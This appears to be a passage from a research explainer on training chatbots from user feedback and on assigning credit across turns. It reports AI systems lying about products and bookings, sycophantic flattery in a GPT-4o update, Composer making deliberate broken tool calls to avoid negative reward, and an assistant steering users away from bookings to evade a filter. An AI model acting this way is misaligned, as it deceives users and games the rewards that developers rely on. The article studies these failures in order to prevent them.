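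The researchers trained two versions of a model on feedback from a language model that chose the better of two conversations. For one version, this evaluator gave feedback right after the conversation. For the other, it first learned what the customer would buy and whether the product met the customer's requirement, as simulated by another language model. When one customer needed a television with 8K resolution, the version trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had it, although none did, while the other version told the truth.

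They then tested both versions with 200 people, using Llama-3-8B as the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the service again. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

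| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the simulated result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Based on the first row, a developer would have no reason to prefer either version, even though one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The immediate rating was a wrong signal because the participants didn't yet know that the advice was false, so dividing it more accurately among the turns wouldn't have helped.

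Liang and colleagues say the improvement occurs because a persuasive chatbot can influence what the user expects to happen, but not what the user learns about the product from the simulation. Simulation works well when one fact settles whether the advice was good. They acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.

Kongsilp found a similar problem in τ²-bench, the second version of the customer-service benchmark used to test FACA. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database, so it can't tell whether the assistant completed the task. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures in which the customer had thanked the assistant.

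Waiting for the result improves the feedback but makes it harder to attribute to a particular turn. The immediate praise for the merge in turn 2 is uninformed, while the later complaint is better informed but comes four more assistant turns after the mistake. Jackson and colleagues expect the same trade-off at Cursor. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, but as agents work alone for longer, the developers expect feedback to be rarer, clearer and about a complete result. It will also cover more of the assistant's decisions.

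### Short-term approval in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

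OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This suggests that the feedback signal itself was wrong. But several things changed in the same update, so the incident doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, or whether some thumbs were attached to the wrong replies.

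Cursor's code-suggestion feature, Tab, avoids most of the attribution problem because users accept or reject each suggestion separately, although acceptance doesn't prove that the code was correct. Cursor reports that a version trained on live data made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Given the same number of opportunities to suggest code, users would accept about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and have fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

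### Limiting the weight of inferred credit

A developer can limit the damage from uncertain turn scores by giving them a small weight. FACA caps the weight of the customer's reactions at 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say this keeps the verified outcome dominant overall and reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that the model will exploit the reactions.

Capping the reaction's weight doesn't protect every turn. Suppose one of eight customers reacts negatively to a turn and the other seven react positively. After normalization, the negative reaction counts as −2.65, or −1.32 with a weight of 0.5. If that conversation succeeded with an outcome advantage of +0.77, the turn's total is −0.55. One misread reaction can therefore give a good turn a negative total. Capping the normalized reaction as well would prevent this.

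In the Meta experiment, even a small weight had side effects. The lower weight of 0.1 produced 35% of the larger weight's gain in hearts, but about 60% of its increase in goodbyes. It avoided the repeated goodbyes and reduced helpfulness much less. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter approach that pursues hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two rewards together.

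### Abstaining when attribution is uncertain

Another safeguard is to give no turn-level score when the evidence is unclear. Kongsilp tested this by building several versions of the model that interprets users' reactions. In one set of runs, the model misclassified polite remarks from disappointed customers as approval, and three of the five assistants collapsed after training on the attempts that drew those remarks. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five assistants stayed close for two weeks to the performance of assistants trained on the true outcome.

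Their performance then slowly declined, and by day 60 it was no better than that of assistants that judged their own work. Abstaining kept the accepted attempts mostly correct but left few of them to learn from. It also couldn't help with the τ²-bench customers, who gave clear thanks for work they didn't know had failed.

Discarding uncertain examples can also create bad incentives, because a model can exploit any discard rule that its own behaviour can trigger. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

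*Learning What to Keep* (2026) trains a model to turn user feedback into reusable rules. It compares each rule with the changes the user asked for. If the match is ambiguous or contradictory, the rule keeps the advantage of the whole output instead of receiving its own. A conversation-level method could similarly fall back on the session score for uncertain turns. The model would then have less to gain from creating confusion, but those turns would again receive the same score as their neighbours.

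### Keeping a verified outcome as the main objective

When a program can check the result, the developer can make that check the main reward and use user reactions for smaller adjustments. FACA does this, but its run with reversed reactions shows that a verified outcome is not enough if the turn scores are consistently wrong and have considerable weight.

For the spreadsheets, a program could check whether the report includes every customer. The report passes after the repair in turn 6, so the conversation would score well even though the user rated it "Bad". The user's anger would then not lower the scores of the admission and the repair, but broadcasting the check's result to every turn would also reward the faulty merge. Running the check after every turn would avoid this, because the merge fails in turn 2 and the corrected version passes in turn 6.

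Such checks cover only what the developer knows how to measure. Cursor reports that live training made Composer's edits 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. Whether an edit remains is harder to influence with a friendly tone than a rating is, but a user may still keep a merge without noticing that it drops rows.

Filtering out harmful conversations is less effective than verifying outcomes. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic examples before training. In the booking task, this could stop the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding general safety data did little to prevent harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on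 standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control. Checking the booking system would have exposed the false claims, but the developer would still need to look separately for attempts to discourage the user.
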